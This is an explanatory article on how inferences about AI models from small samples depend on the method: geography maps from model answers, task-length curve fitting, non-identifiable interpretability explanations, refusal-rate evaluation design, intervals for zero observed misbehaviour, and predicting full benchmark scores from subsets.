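# How conclusions from a few measurements of an AI model depend on the inference method

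## Measurements, inference methods and inferred pictures

Researchers describe AI models from small samples of what the models do. An evaluator gives a language model (a neural network trained to continue text) a few dozen tasks and reports how long a task it can handle. An interpretability researcher records some of its activations, the numbers the network computes internally while processing an input, and reports how it represents a concept. Both reports cover far more than anyone observed. The rest is inferred, using a method that rests on its own assumptions, such as that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer or that a concept corresponds to a straight direction among the activations. Part of the description can therefore be an artefact, meaning that it comes from the method and not from the model.

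### The land-or-water map

In 2025 a writer who posts as henry drew maps of the world out of language models' answers. The procedure took coordinates from a grid over the globe and put each pair to the model in a separate prompt, with the instruction to reply "Land" or "Water" and nothing else. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and some providers let users read those probabilities. Where they did, henry rescaled the two relevant ones to add up to 1:

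land score = P("Land") / (P("Land") + P("Water"))

Where they did not, henry usually asked the same question four times at temperature 1 (the model's randomness setting) and took the fraction of "Land" replies. Willison (2025) describes the chart for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in *How Does A Blind Model See The Earth?*, a blog post about the experiment. The chart has longitude along the bottom and latitude up the side, with blue for a score of 0 and green for a score of 1, and the continents are easy to recognise. Small models did much worse. One with 500 million parameters gave land everywhere, and one from the same family with 7 billion gave a few smooth blobs in roughly the right places.

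At each grid point, henry measured the relative probability of two words after one particular prompt. Much of what else the maps show comes from the procedure. Most maps have one pixel for every 2 degrees, which makes 180 × 90 = 16,200 pixels, and near the equator 2 degrees is about 220 kilometres. Each pixel takes the colour of a single sampled point, so the map will usually miss a narrow strait, whatever the model would have answered there. The map projection stretches everything near the poles. The rescaling hides how often the model would have ignored the instruction: probabilities of 72% and 24% for the two words give a land score of 0.75, and so do 3% and 1%. A map made from four replies per point can have only five shades. For one expensive model, henry could afford only one reply per point, so that map has no intermediate shades. Someone comparing it with a map made from probabilities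 might think the model behind the probability map is less certain, but henry measured that model more finely.

The blobs of land in the small models' pictures impressed henry most. The argument was that rote memorisation of particular places should produce spikes of land around population centres, so smooth shapes suggest that the model has compressed its geography and has some internal notion of distance. This is a reasonable guess, but it depends on what memorisation would look like at this resolution. Most spikes 50 kilometres wide would fall between grid points and not appear in the picture. A model that had stored some towns and answered "Land" anywhere near them would also draw smooth blobs.

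Separate evidence on memorisation comes from *GPSBench*, in which Truong, Lau and Qi (2026) asked 14 language models to name the place at given coordinates, then shifted the coordinates by random amounts on a scale of 10 metres to 1 kilometre. Accuracy stayed within 79–82% for the country and 6–9% for the city. They take this as a sign that the models do not rely on memorised strings of coordinates. The result is evidence against exact matching of digits, but weaker evidence against a stored table that the model searches for the nearest entry, since a shift of 1 kilometre seldom changes which city is nearest, and city accuracy was already too low to fall much. Another of their tests gives stronger evidence against memorisation. Given a city's name and one of its coordinates, the models supplied the other to within a tenth of a degree only 8.3% of the time on average, which is hard to reconcile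 with their having memorised a whole gazetteer.

Readers of henry's post raised a different objection. Jorgensen thought that such pictures "underestimate" what models have learned about geography, because a person might draw a decent world map from memory and still be unable to say what lies at a given latitude and longitude. Another reader had earlier got recognisable countries out of GPT-4 by asking it to write drawing code. *GPT4GEO* (2023) used a third method, asking GPT-4 for the outline of a country, river or lake as a list of about 50 coordinate pairs in clockwise order. In the post, henry had deliberately avoided asking for a whole map, expecting a caricature with little connection to the model's geographical knowledge. These people disagree about the target quantity, which is the exact quantity the conclusion is about, though none of them disputes the 16,200 answers. The target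 could be the probability of "Land" at these coordinates under this prompt, or it could be what the model has learned about the shape of the continents. The same answers can be good evidence for the first and poor evidence for the second.

### What belongs to the measurement and what to the method

A measurement is one observation of a model, either a scored answer to a prompt or a reading of its activations. The prompt's wording and the sampling settings are part of the measurement. *Geography According to ChatGPT* (Janowicz, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.1 received two versions of a trivial request, 200 times each at a temperature of 0.3. The model answered Japan 168 times to "Name a country, please." and Canada 104 times to "Please name a country." The most common answer depended on the wording, so a test using only one version could not establish "the model's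 favourite country" independently of the prompt.

The quality of a temperature map inferred from a model can also depend on the prompt. Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 points on land, ten times per point, and compared the averaged answers with a standard reconstruction of the climate record. They ran 13 model configurations with and without the names of the country, region and city in the prompt. Leaving the names out raised the typical error by 27% on average. For GPT-5-mini it rose from 3.68 °C to 5.57 °C, while several other models hardly changed. A model that guessed too cold with the place names also guessed too cold without them, so the direction of the error can be attributed to the model more safely than its size.

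An inference method has three parts. Its assumed form is the kind of answer it can return, such as a straight line, an S-shaped curve or a single score. Its fitting rule uses the measurements to select one answer of that form, for instance the curve under which the observed results were most probable. Its settings are the remaining choices, such as which data to drop, how strongly to smooth and where to put a threshold. The result is an inferred picture, which may be a curve, a score, a map, a ranking, a direction or a diagram.

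For the land-or-water map, the assumed form is a grid of cells with one colour each, and the fitting rule copies the land score at each sampled point into its cell. Grid spacing, projection and colour scale are settings. Researchers can also read maps from activations, where the effect of the assumed form is even clearer. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, linear probes (linear formulas trained to read a property from activations) give an atlas when fitted to latitude and longitude and a globe when fitted to three-dimensional coordinates.

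### Two curves through four results

In an invented example, a model attempts tasks that take a skilled person 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes. It makes ten attempts at each length and succeeds 10, 9, 6 and 4 times. These forty measurements are summarised as four success rates. The aim is to find the task length at which the success rate falls to a given level. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calls such a length a time horizon.

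Both methods below use the logarithm of task length, so each doubling counts as one step. The four tasks are 0, 2, 4 and 6 doublings above one minute.

Linear interpolation joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Between 16 and 64 minutes the success rate drops from 60% to 40%, so it passes 50% halfway, at 5 doublings from one minute, or 32 minutes. Between 4 and 16 minutes it drops from 90% to 60%, so it reaches 80% a third of the way along, at 2.67 doublings, or about 6.3 minutes. No measured rate is below 40%, so estimating where the rate reaches 10% requires extending the last segment. That segment loses 10 percentage points per doubling, so the rate falls the remaining 30 points in three more doublings, from 64 to 512 minutes.

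The other method assumes a logistic curve, an S-shape that flattens out towards 100% at one end and 0% at the other:

success rate at t minutes = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b · log₂ t)))

The fitting rule is maximum likelihood, which selects the a and b that make the forty observed results most probable. This gives a ≈ 3.59 and b ≈ 0.706. The curve crosses 50% where log₂ t = a/b ≈ 5.09, or t ≈ 34 minutes, and the other lengths follow in the same way.

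| Success rate | Linear interpolation | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.3 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| 50% | 32 minutes | 34 minutes |
| 10% | 512 minutes | about 300 minutes |

The methods nearly agree on the 50% length, so the choice between them matters little for a report that gives only that number. They differ most on the 10% length, which is beyond the longest task and so not constrained by measurements on both sides. The 80% length lies between two tested lengths, but the estimates still differ by more than a third, because the logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters and cannot pass through all four success rates. It puts success at 16 minutes at 68%, while the observed rate is 60%. Staying within the measured range gives some protection, but four lengths cover that range thinly. Testing a few tasks of 6, 8 and 10 minutes would determine the 80% length far more precisely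 than either curve does.

### Sampling error and dependence on the method

With only ten attempts per length, a second batch of ten would probably give different counts. This sampling error shrinks with more data of the same kind. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the logistic curve's 50% length at roughly 14 to 84 minutes, which is far wider than the gap between 32 and 34 minutes. At the 10% length, the interval runs from about 39 minutes to 37 hours. With this little data, sampling error affects the estimates much more than the choice of method does.

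Now suppose the evaluator makes 10,000 attempts at each length and the success rates are exactly the same. The two estimates of the 10% length don't change, but their intervals narrow to about 280–315 minutes for the logistic curve and 420–620 minutes for the extended line. Both estimates are now quite precise, but they contradict each other because their intervals don't overlap.

More attempts at the same four lengths would still be useful. With 10,000 attempts, the gap at 16 minutes between the logistic curve's 68% and the observed 60% is far too large to be chance, so the evaluator would have to drop or modify the curve. That wouldn't show that the straight line is right. Interpolation passes through every observed rate by construction, so no number of attempts at these lengths could provide evidence against it. Extended past 64 minutes, the line reaches 0% success at 1,024 minutes and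 then goes negative. A measurement at a new length would help the evaluator choose between the two methods. At 256 minutes, the line predicts 20% success and the logistic curve about 11%, and a few hundred attempts could distinguish between these predictions.

### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies the ways such inferences go wrong into four failure modes. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the usual analysis indicated a response. The paper is about explanations of neural networks' inner workings, but the failure modes apply equally well to the task example.

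Estimation error is variation across datasets, random seeds and fitting choices, together with statistical lapses such as running many tests without correcting for their number. The interval of 14 to 84 minutes is an example. Misspecification means that even the best member of the assumed form fits badly, as the logistic curve does once there are 10,000 attempts to compare it with. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Sometimes a researcher measures a different quantity from the one the claim is about. In the paper's example, a researcher shows that a linear formula can read a concept off a network's activations and then reports that the network computes the concept. Jorgensen makes the same type of complaint about the land-or-water map.

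Misspecification and non-identifiability are easy to run together, and the paper gives definitions that keep them apart. It describes an interpretability task by the queries an explanation has to answer, the explanations it admits, and a measure of error. Every admissible explanation e then has an expected error:

L(e) = average over the queries of D(true answer, answer given by e)

Here D is the error measure. If the smallest achievable L is large, the task is misspecified. If more than one explanation achieves the smallest L, and they differ in ways the researcher has not agreed to ignore, the task is not identifiable.

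In the task example, the queries are the success rates at the four lengths. If the inference method allows every curve that never rises, infinitely many curves have zero error, and their 10% lengths can lie anywhere past 64 minutes. Restricting the method to logistic curves leaves a single best fit, and therefore a single 10% length, but none of the forty measurements supports that restriction beyond 64 minutes.

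*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that better uncertainty estimates do not by themselves stop conclusions from depending on the inference method. When several explanations fit the queries, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For example, the interval of 280 to 315 minutes assumes a logistic curve. It shows how far that curve might shift with a new batch of attempts, but it does not reflect the fact that a different curve through the same four points gives 512 minutes.

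## Stating the conclusion and checking whether the data can settle it

The 10% task length was well defined, even though the four measured lengths weren't enough to determine it. Many conclusions about AI models are vaguer. For example, two evaluators could agree that "the model refuses harmful requests" and still disagree about which requests are harmful, whether a lecture followed by half the instructions is a refusal, and how often the model may comply before the claim becomes false.

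To turn the claim into a target quantity, an evaluator has to specify a population of inputs, a way of getting replies and a scoring rule. For example, the target could be the percentage of requests for weapon-making instructions that the model refuses, where the requests are those that users of a particular chat service send in a month, the model runs under the service's normal settings, and a reply counts as a refusal if it contains none of the instructions. This may be the wrong population for some purposes, but anyone can now see that and argue about it.

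The claim may also be causal. Someone who says that a model refuses harmful requests often means that it refuses them because they are harmful. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines the same ambiguity in claims about activations. Predicting refusals from a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer computes whether to refuse. If replacing those activations changes the refusal rate, they affect refusals under the tested conditions, but they may not be the refusal mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusals). If a researcher finds an edit that would have made the model refuse one particular prompt, the conclusion applies only to that run of the model.

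### A model that refuses rude harmful requests

In an invented example, an evaluator sends a model a batch of polite harmless requests and a batch of rude harmful ones. The model refuses 0% of the polite harmless requests and 80% of the rude harmful ones. Here are three explanations, with the refusal rates they predict for all four combinations of tone and topic:

| | Polite, harmless | Rude, harmful | Polite, harmful | Rude, harmless |
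|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0% | 80% | no data | no data |
| Topic decides | 0% | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Tone decides | 0% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Half each | 0% | 80% | 40% | 40% |

All three fit the data perfectly but disagree completely about polite harmful requests. A safety evaluator probably cares most about these requests, since a person who wants something dangerous can easily ask for it politely.

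Suppose a harmful topic adds *a* percentage points to the refusal rate and a rude tone adds *b*. The polite harmless batch involves neither, so it gives no information about *a* or *b*. The rude harmful batch involves both, so *a* + *b* = 80. The predicted refusal rate for polite harmful requests is *a*, which can be anything from 0 to 80.

As with the four task lengths, more data of the same kind doesn't help. After 10,000 rude harmful requests, the evaluator would know a + b to within a percentage point but still not know how much of it is a and how much is b. Thirty polite harmful requests would nearly always distinguish between the three explanations, which predict about 24, 0 and 12 refusals.

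However, the algebra assumes that the effects of topic and tone add up. Suppose the model refuses 80% of the polite harmful requests. This rules out "tone decides" and "half each", and if the effects add up, *b* must be 0. But the model might refuse 80% of all requests that are harmful, rude or both. That would produce the same three results, and only measuring the rude harmless cell could reveal the difference. So the third cell shows how the model treats polite harmful requests, but determining whether tone matters at all requires either the fourth cell or an assumption.

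Researchers who study activations can run into the same problem. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. It provably recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the texts, the method recovers something that corresponds to neither of them separately.

### Which quantities are identifiable

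A target quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely under the stated assumptions. In the usual statistical definition, a model with parameters θ is identifiable if different parameter values always give different distributions of the observable data:

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′

In the refusal example, θ is the pair (a, b). The pairs (80, 0), (0, 80) and (40, 40) produce the same results in the two measured cells, so the data identify the sum a + b but not the pair itself. Joshi and colleagues use the term equivalence class for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Here, the class is every pair that adds up to 80. The data can settle any quantity that has the same value throughout the class.

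It follows that the same measurements can be enough for one conclusion and useless for another. Suppose 30% of the harmful requests that users send are polite, and the rude ones in the test resemble the rude ones users send. The overall refusal rate for harmful requests is then

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × (refusal rate for polite harmful requests)

The unknown rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the total lies between 56% and 86%. These bounds show that the model refuses more than half of these requests, without any assumptions about topic and tone, but they give no information about whether politeness defeats the refusals.

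### The formal version

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* assigns each explanation an expected error, L, which can weight some questions more than others. The researcher chooses these weights, μ, the set of admissible explanations, E, and the error measure, D. All three choices affect whether a single explanation has the smallest L, and so whether the task is identifiable.

In the refusal example, E contains the three explanations in the table, each question is "What is the refusal rate in this cell?", and D is the gap in percentage points. If μ puts half its weight on each measured cell, all three explanations have L = 0. If μ instead puts a third of its weight on each measured cell and a third on polite harmful requests, and the true rate for those requests is 80%, "topic decides" still has L = 0, but "half each" has L = 40/3 ≈ 13.3 and "tone decides" has L = 80/3 ≈ 26.7.

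If at least one admissible explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions can rule out other perfect explanations, but removing questions never does, so a researcher can't make an explanation unique by asking fewer questions. Shrinking E can make an explanation unique, but it can be a cheat. An evaluator who admits only "topic decides" will find that it is the unique best explanation, whatever the model does. The paper allows such restrictions but requires researchers to report them, so that readers can treat them as assumptions.

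Many familiar scores have this form. For the accuracy of a linear probe, the questions are which label goes with which activations, and E is the set of linear formulas. Researchers often judge a circuit, a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces a behaviour, by removing everything outside it and comparing the output with that of the whole network. Both scores measure how well one explanation does, but many others may do equally well, even if the probe is 95% accurate or the circuit makes no errors.

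### Too little data, or too many mechanisms

The paper separates two sources of non-identifiability because they have different remedies. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the data equally well but have different implications beyond it, as in the refusal example. The main remedy is to restrict E, for instance by limiting how complicated a linear probe may be. This is reasonable when a researcher has thousands of activations and could never observe every combination. When the missing measurement takes as little work as sending thirty polite requests, making it is much better than assuming the answer.

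Overdetermination means that the system contains several mechanisms, each sufficient for the behaviour. The paper illustrates this with a tiny network in which the input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher tests each candidate circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking whether the output still equals X. The circuit with only A, the circuit with only B, and the circuit with both all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the one with both, but since A and B play identical roles, no rule that treats them alike can choose between the remaining two.

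In this example, the researcher can settle the question with more interventions. The researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, and the network outputs 1. If B were the whole mechanism, changing A would have no effect and the output would be 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A as the whole mechanism in the same way, which leaves the circuit containing both. This was easy because the researcher knew where to intervene. In a large network, some redundant pathways may operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that separate them is an open problem.

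### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively to find out how often explanations are unique in practice. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They looked for explanations in two ways.

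One search began with the network and tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running the remainder on XOR inputs. It found 85 circuits that made no errors. It then labelled the neurons in each of these circuits with logic gates such as AND and OR, layer by layer, and kept every labelling consistent with the activations. This gave an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

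In the other search, the researchers started with two formulas for XOR and tried to match each formula's intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They tested the matches with interchange interventions, recording some neurons' activations on one input, inserting them while the network processed another input, and checking whether the output changed as the formula predicted. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each formula.

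So zero circuit error, consistency with the activations and a perfect interchange score each left more than one explanation. Sparsity did not single one out either, and Méloux and colleagues question whether anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation for having one more node.

Having several explanations isn't always a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on a chosen level of abstraction, so one circuit will have several interpretations. Méloux and colleagues exclude this harmless case by fixing both the behaviour and the type of explanation. They call two explanations incompatible if their algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is located in different parts of the network.

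The totals still exaggerate how different the explanations are. Méloux and colleagues list detailed results for a second XOR network, where 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed the interchange test. Two of the four amount to "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", which are logically equivalent and use the same neurons with the meanings of 0 and 1 swapped. In one circuit with 24 labellings, the first two labellings differ only in how the last neuron would respond to a combination of signals that never occurs in normal operation. Removing these near-duplicates would still leave more than one explanation, because two different neurons in the same network can each represent "at least one".

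As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with formulas. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between a formula and their neurons, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This gives some reason for optimism about larger models, which must fit many tasks into the same components. However, when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

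### Language models

A few examples are enough to show that a language model's circuit for a task isn't unique, even though nobody can enumerate all the circuits. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which GPT-2 must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. After finding one subgraph that did the task, they searched for another, penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about 4% of all the connections in either. With everything outside it set to zero, each subgraph chose the correct name 100% of the time. The researchers also found a subgraph of just three connections, and could still find other good subgraphs after removing any one of the three.

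This is good evidence against calling any of these subgraphs "the" circuit for the task, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 normally runs several separate mechanisms. The score requires only that the correct name be more probable than the wrong one, and the search uses that score to choose from roughly 32,500 connections, so it might assemble a subgraph that does the task in a way the full model doesn't. Finding out whether GPT-2 normally uses these mechanisms would require intervening on the intact model.

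Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, intervened on otherwise intact models, though on a small scale. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as who the main character is. This often changed the preferred answer, for example from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing all 12 activations changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it.

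Separate subsets seem to be more common when the model is less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the gap between the model's scores for the original answer and the alternative. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a gap below 4 and in 4 of 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact split deserves little weight, but the direction makes sense. When a model is close to switching answers, a small change almost anywhere is enough to switch it. Some of the apparent redundancy therefore comes from using a change of answer as the test.

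### Whether a unique answer is necessary

One reply is that scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the same data, partly by simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop criteria of this kind for interpretability. They start from a case in which two groups of researchers explained the same algorithmic task with inconsistent mechanisms. They acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. These measures include the number of entities an explanation posits, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that generates it.

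In the refusal example, simplicity counts against "half each", which needs two factors. It doesn't help the evaluator choose between "topic decides" and "tone decides", which have one factor each but predict refusal rates of 80% and 0% for polite harmful requests. Simplicity is most useful when the rival explanations differ clearly in complexity and there is independent reason to expect the model to be simple in that respect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have another criterion, fruitfulness, which is the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when it was proposed. Fruitfulness would distinguish between these two explanations, but the evaluator would first have to send some polite harmful requests.

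A more radical reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it is useful. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and some successes support it. Joshi and colleagues mention work in which researchers induced refusals by adding a direction to a model's activations, and other work in which concepts extracted from a model improved the play of chess grandmasters. Both uses could succeed even if other directions or concepts would have worked too.

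This seems right as long as the use stays close to the conditions of the test. If a service receives only polite harmless requests and rude harmful ones, all three explanations predict its refusals equally well, and there is no need to choose between them. The choice matters a lot once users start rephrasing their requests. Joshi and colleagues want to keep the practical successes and use identifiability to explain when they should carry over to new conditions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a usefulness score needs to be compared with the score for a system that lacks the feature, such as a network with random weights.

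A realist, someone who thinks that a network implements one particular algorithm, might object that counting rival explanations shows only how weak the tests are. Méloux and colleagues accept that there may be a true algorithm, but reply that recovering it requires evidence that singles it out, so realists have more reason than anyone to care about identifiability. The realist is right about the network with two copying components, because its true mechanism uses both and setting each component by hand reveals it. Interventions might also reveal the true mechanism in a large language model, but someone would have to find the right ones first. Méloux and colleagues also raise the possibility that no such evidence exists for some questions. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so no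 experiment can distinguish them.

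## Choosing test items and predicting a full score from them

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model misbehaves on a defined population of requests. The evaluator draws 20 requests at random, and the model behaves well on all of them. The true rate of misbehavior could still be much higher than the observed 0%. If it were 10%, the model would behave well on all 20 requests 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time.

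### Intervals for no misbehaviour in 20 trials

A 95% interval should contain the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Three common formulas give upper limits of 0%, 16.1% and 16.8%.

The 0% comes from the normal interval in introductory textbooks:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n)

When the observed rate is 0, the square root is 0 and the interval has no width. This is because the formula treats the observed rate as the true rate, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. If the true rate were 0, the model would never misbehave and every sample would give the same result.

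The Wilson interval instead uses the sampling variation that each candidate rate p would produce. It keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. With no misbehaviour, this means

p ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1.96² / (n + 1.96²) = 3.84 / 23.84, or 16.1%.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval does not use the normal approximation. It includes every p for which a clean run has a probability of at least 2.5%, so solving (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.025 gives its upper limit, 16.8%. The threshold is 2.5% because a two-sided interval allows half of its 5% error at each end. An evaluator who decided before testing to report only an upper limit could use the full 5%, which gives 13.9%.

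For a safety claim, the exact interval is better because it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. The Wilson interval contains it about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some rates. It's usually narrower and is a good default for ordinary scores, such as 14 correct answers out of 20. The normal interval is a bad choice for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%.

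All three formulas assume independent draws from the population, so twenty replies to one prompt give an upper limit on the misbehaviour rate for that prompt only. Even with independent draws, it takes 368 trials without misbehaviour to bring the exact two-sided limit below 1%, and forecasting behaviour much rarer than that requires further assumptions.

### Borrowing information from other models

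Benchmarks can have thousands of items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, cite a case in which evaluating one large model on a collection of benchmarks took 4,200 GPU hours. The simplest way to reduce the compute is to run the model on a random sample of items and report its average score. If the true score is 70%, a sample of 50 items has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, so the estimate is typically off by about 5 points. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

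Other methods try to do better by using results from source models, which have already answered every item. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, looked for representative items. They found that for many pairs of items, source models that were more confident in the correct answer to one were also more confident in the correct answer to the other, so running both is mostly redundant. Their algorithm clusters the items and picks one from each cluster. A new model's score is its average confidence in the correct answers to the chosen items, weighted by cluster size. With 1 to 30 items, this ranked models better than random sampling did. They warn that the method works only if the new model shares the source models' correlations, which isn't always the case.

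Item response theory, which comes from educational and psychological testing, estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every model jointly. A common form is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The fitting rule looks for values that make the source models' right and wrong answers probable. For a new model, the evaluator keeps the item values, estimates θ from the few items the model answered, and calculates its expected score on the rest.

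Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items, with b = −1, 0 and 2, and a = 1 throughout. A new model attempts only the easy items and gets 88% right. This implies θ ≈ 1, so the predicted success rates are 73% on medium items and 27% on hard ones, and the predicted full score is 63%. If the curve is right, 63% is a much better estimate of the full score than 88%. But the model hasn't attempted any medium or hard items, so the 73% and 27% come from the assumed curve and the source models. A model that is unusually good at hard items would get the same prediction.

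The data also determine ability and difficulty only relative to each other. Adding 1 to every θ and every b changes none of the probabilities, so researchers fix the scale by convention, such as by setting the average ability to 0. This is harmless when models share items. But if two groups of models answer different items, high scores in one group could mean that its models are capable or that its items are easy.

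Regression makes no attempt to estimate difficulty or ability. In the version that Zhang and colleagues tested, the procedure is:

1. Collect the source models' results on every item, and calculate their full scores.
2. Draw 50 items at random.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts a source model's full score from its 50 results: predicted score = c + w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀, where each x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
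4. Run the new model on the same 50 items and put its results into the formula.

Some benchmarks had only about 60 source models, so ordinary regression could fit 50 weights to noise. Zhang and colleagues used ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared this procedure with ten others. Five of the eleven methods came from earlier work: the plain sample average, two methods based on representative items, and two based on item response theory. The six methods new to this problem were sampling plus regression, a search through 10,000 random samples for the one that worked best with regression, two methods that choose items and weights together, one that fills in missing results by assuming that a few underlying factors explain all the results, and a correction to the sample average.

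The 19 benchmarks cover language tasks and one image-classification task, each with results from more than 80 models. In the easier test, a random 75% of the models were source models and the rest played the part of new ones. In the harder test, the worst-scoring half were source models and the best-scoring 30% were the new ones. Each new model answered 50 items, and the researchers repeated everything 100 times. Here are the average errors in percentage points for seven of the methods, with an extra column for 200 items:

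| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sample average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Sampling plus regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 samples plus regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Representative items, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Item response theory blended with weighted items | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
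| Corrected sample average | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, regression on a random sample beat all earlier methods. Searching 10,000 samples reduced the error by only another 0.2 points, so carefully selecting items seems to matter much less than learning how the sample relates to the full score. The weighted representative items did no better than a plain average. This doesn't contradict Vivek and colleagues' results, because they used the models' confidence where Zhang and colleagues used right and wrong answers, and they cared mainly about ranking.

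For stronger models, sampling plus regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Going from 50 to 200 items more than halved the plain average's error but barely reduced regression's, which was still 11.1 points. This is probably partly because regression learns which items separate the source models from one another. If every source model failed an item, ridge regression gives it a weight of zero, so a new model gets no credit for solving it. Adding more such items would not remove the bias.

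The harder test is more demanding than many real cases because it leaves out the models between the bottom half and the top 30%, while someone evaluating a new release often has results for its immediate predecessors. But the problem also appeared with another split. On the image benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tried source models with accuracies below 80%. Regression still beat the plain average for new models in that range, but its predictions were much worse for models above 80%.

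### The corrected sample average

The correction uses augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), a technique that statisticians developed for missing data. For each new model, the evaluator fits a formula that predicts whether it will get an item right from which source models got that item right. The new model's results on the n sampled items are the training data. The evaluator then applies the formula to all N items and calculates

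estimate = sample average + (N − n)/N × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on tested items)

Suppose a model gets 60% of 50 sampled items right on a benchmark of 1,000. The predictions average 60% on those 50 items and 64% on the other 950, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than the rest of the benchmark. The estimated full score is 60 + 0.95 × 4 = 63.8%.

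If the source models' results are useless for predicting the new model's, a well-fitted formula gives almost the same prediction for every item, so the correction is close to zero and the estimate is roughly the sample average. As the sample grows, the estimate approaches the true score even if the predictions are poor. Sampling plus regression lacks this guarantee because its formula depends entirely on the source models.

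In the harder test, AIPW had a lower error than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but the average reduction was only 12.6% with 50 items and 2.3% with 200. Zhang and colleagues also found that AIPW's accuracy depends on how similar the new model is to the source models. They measured similarity by how often two models are right or wrong on the same items, beyond what chance would produce. For example, two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of items by chance. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, their similarity is 0.5. On the image benchmark, AIPW with 50 items had a lower average error than plain sampling with 100, but its error was higher for the models least similar to the source models.

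On average, plain sampling with 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, while three methods had errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points with 50. This contradicts the paper's claim that plain sampling with twice the data beats every method, even for similar models. The claim does hold for the averages on stronger models, where plain sampling with 100 items had an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 had 4.0.

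### Which items the evaluator keeps

A model's score on a reduced benchmark depends on which items are kept, even when no method is used to predict the full score. In *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation*, El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) cut down two tests of social bias with about 2,000 questions each. They made five subsets containing half of each test and five containing about an eighth, and ran three models on them. Accuracy, the frequency of biased reasoning and the quality of reasoning varied more across the small subsets than across the large ones in all 18 comparisons. One model scored 92.2% on a full test, and its accuracy on the small subsets of that test had a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

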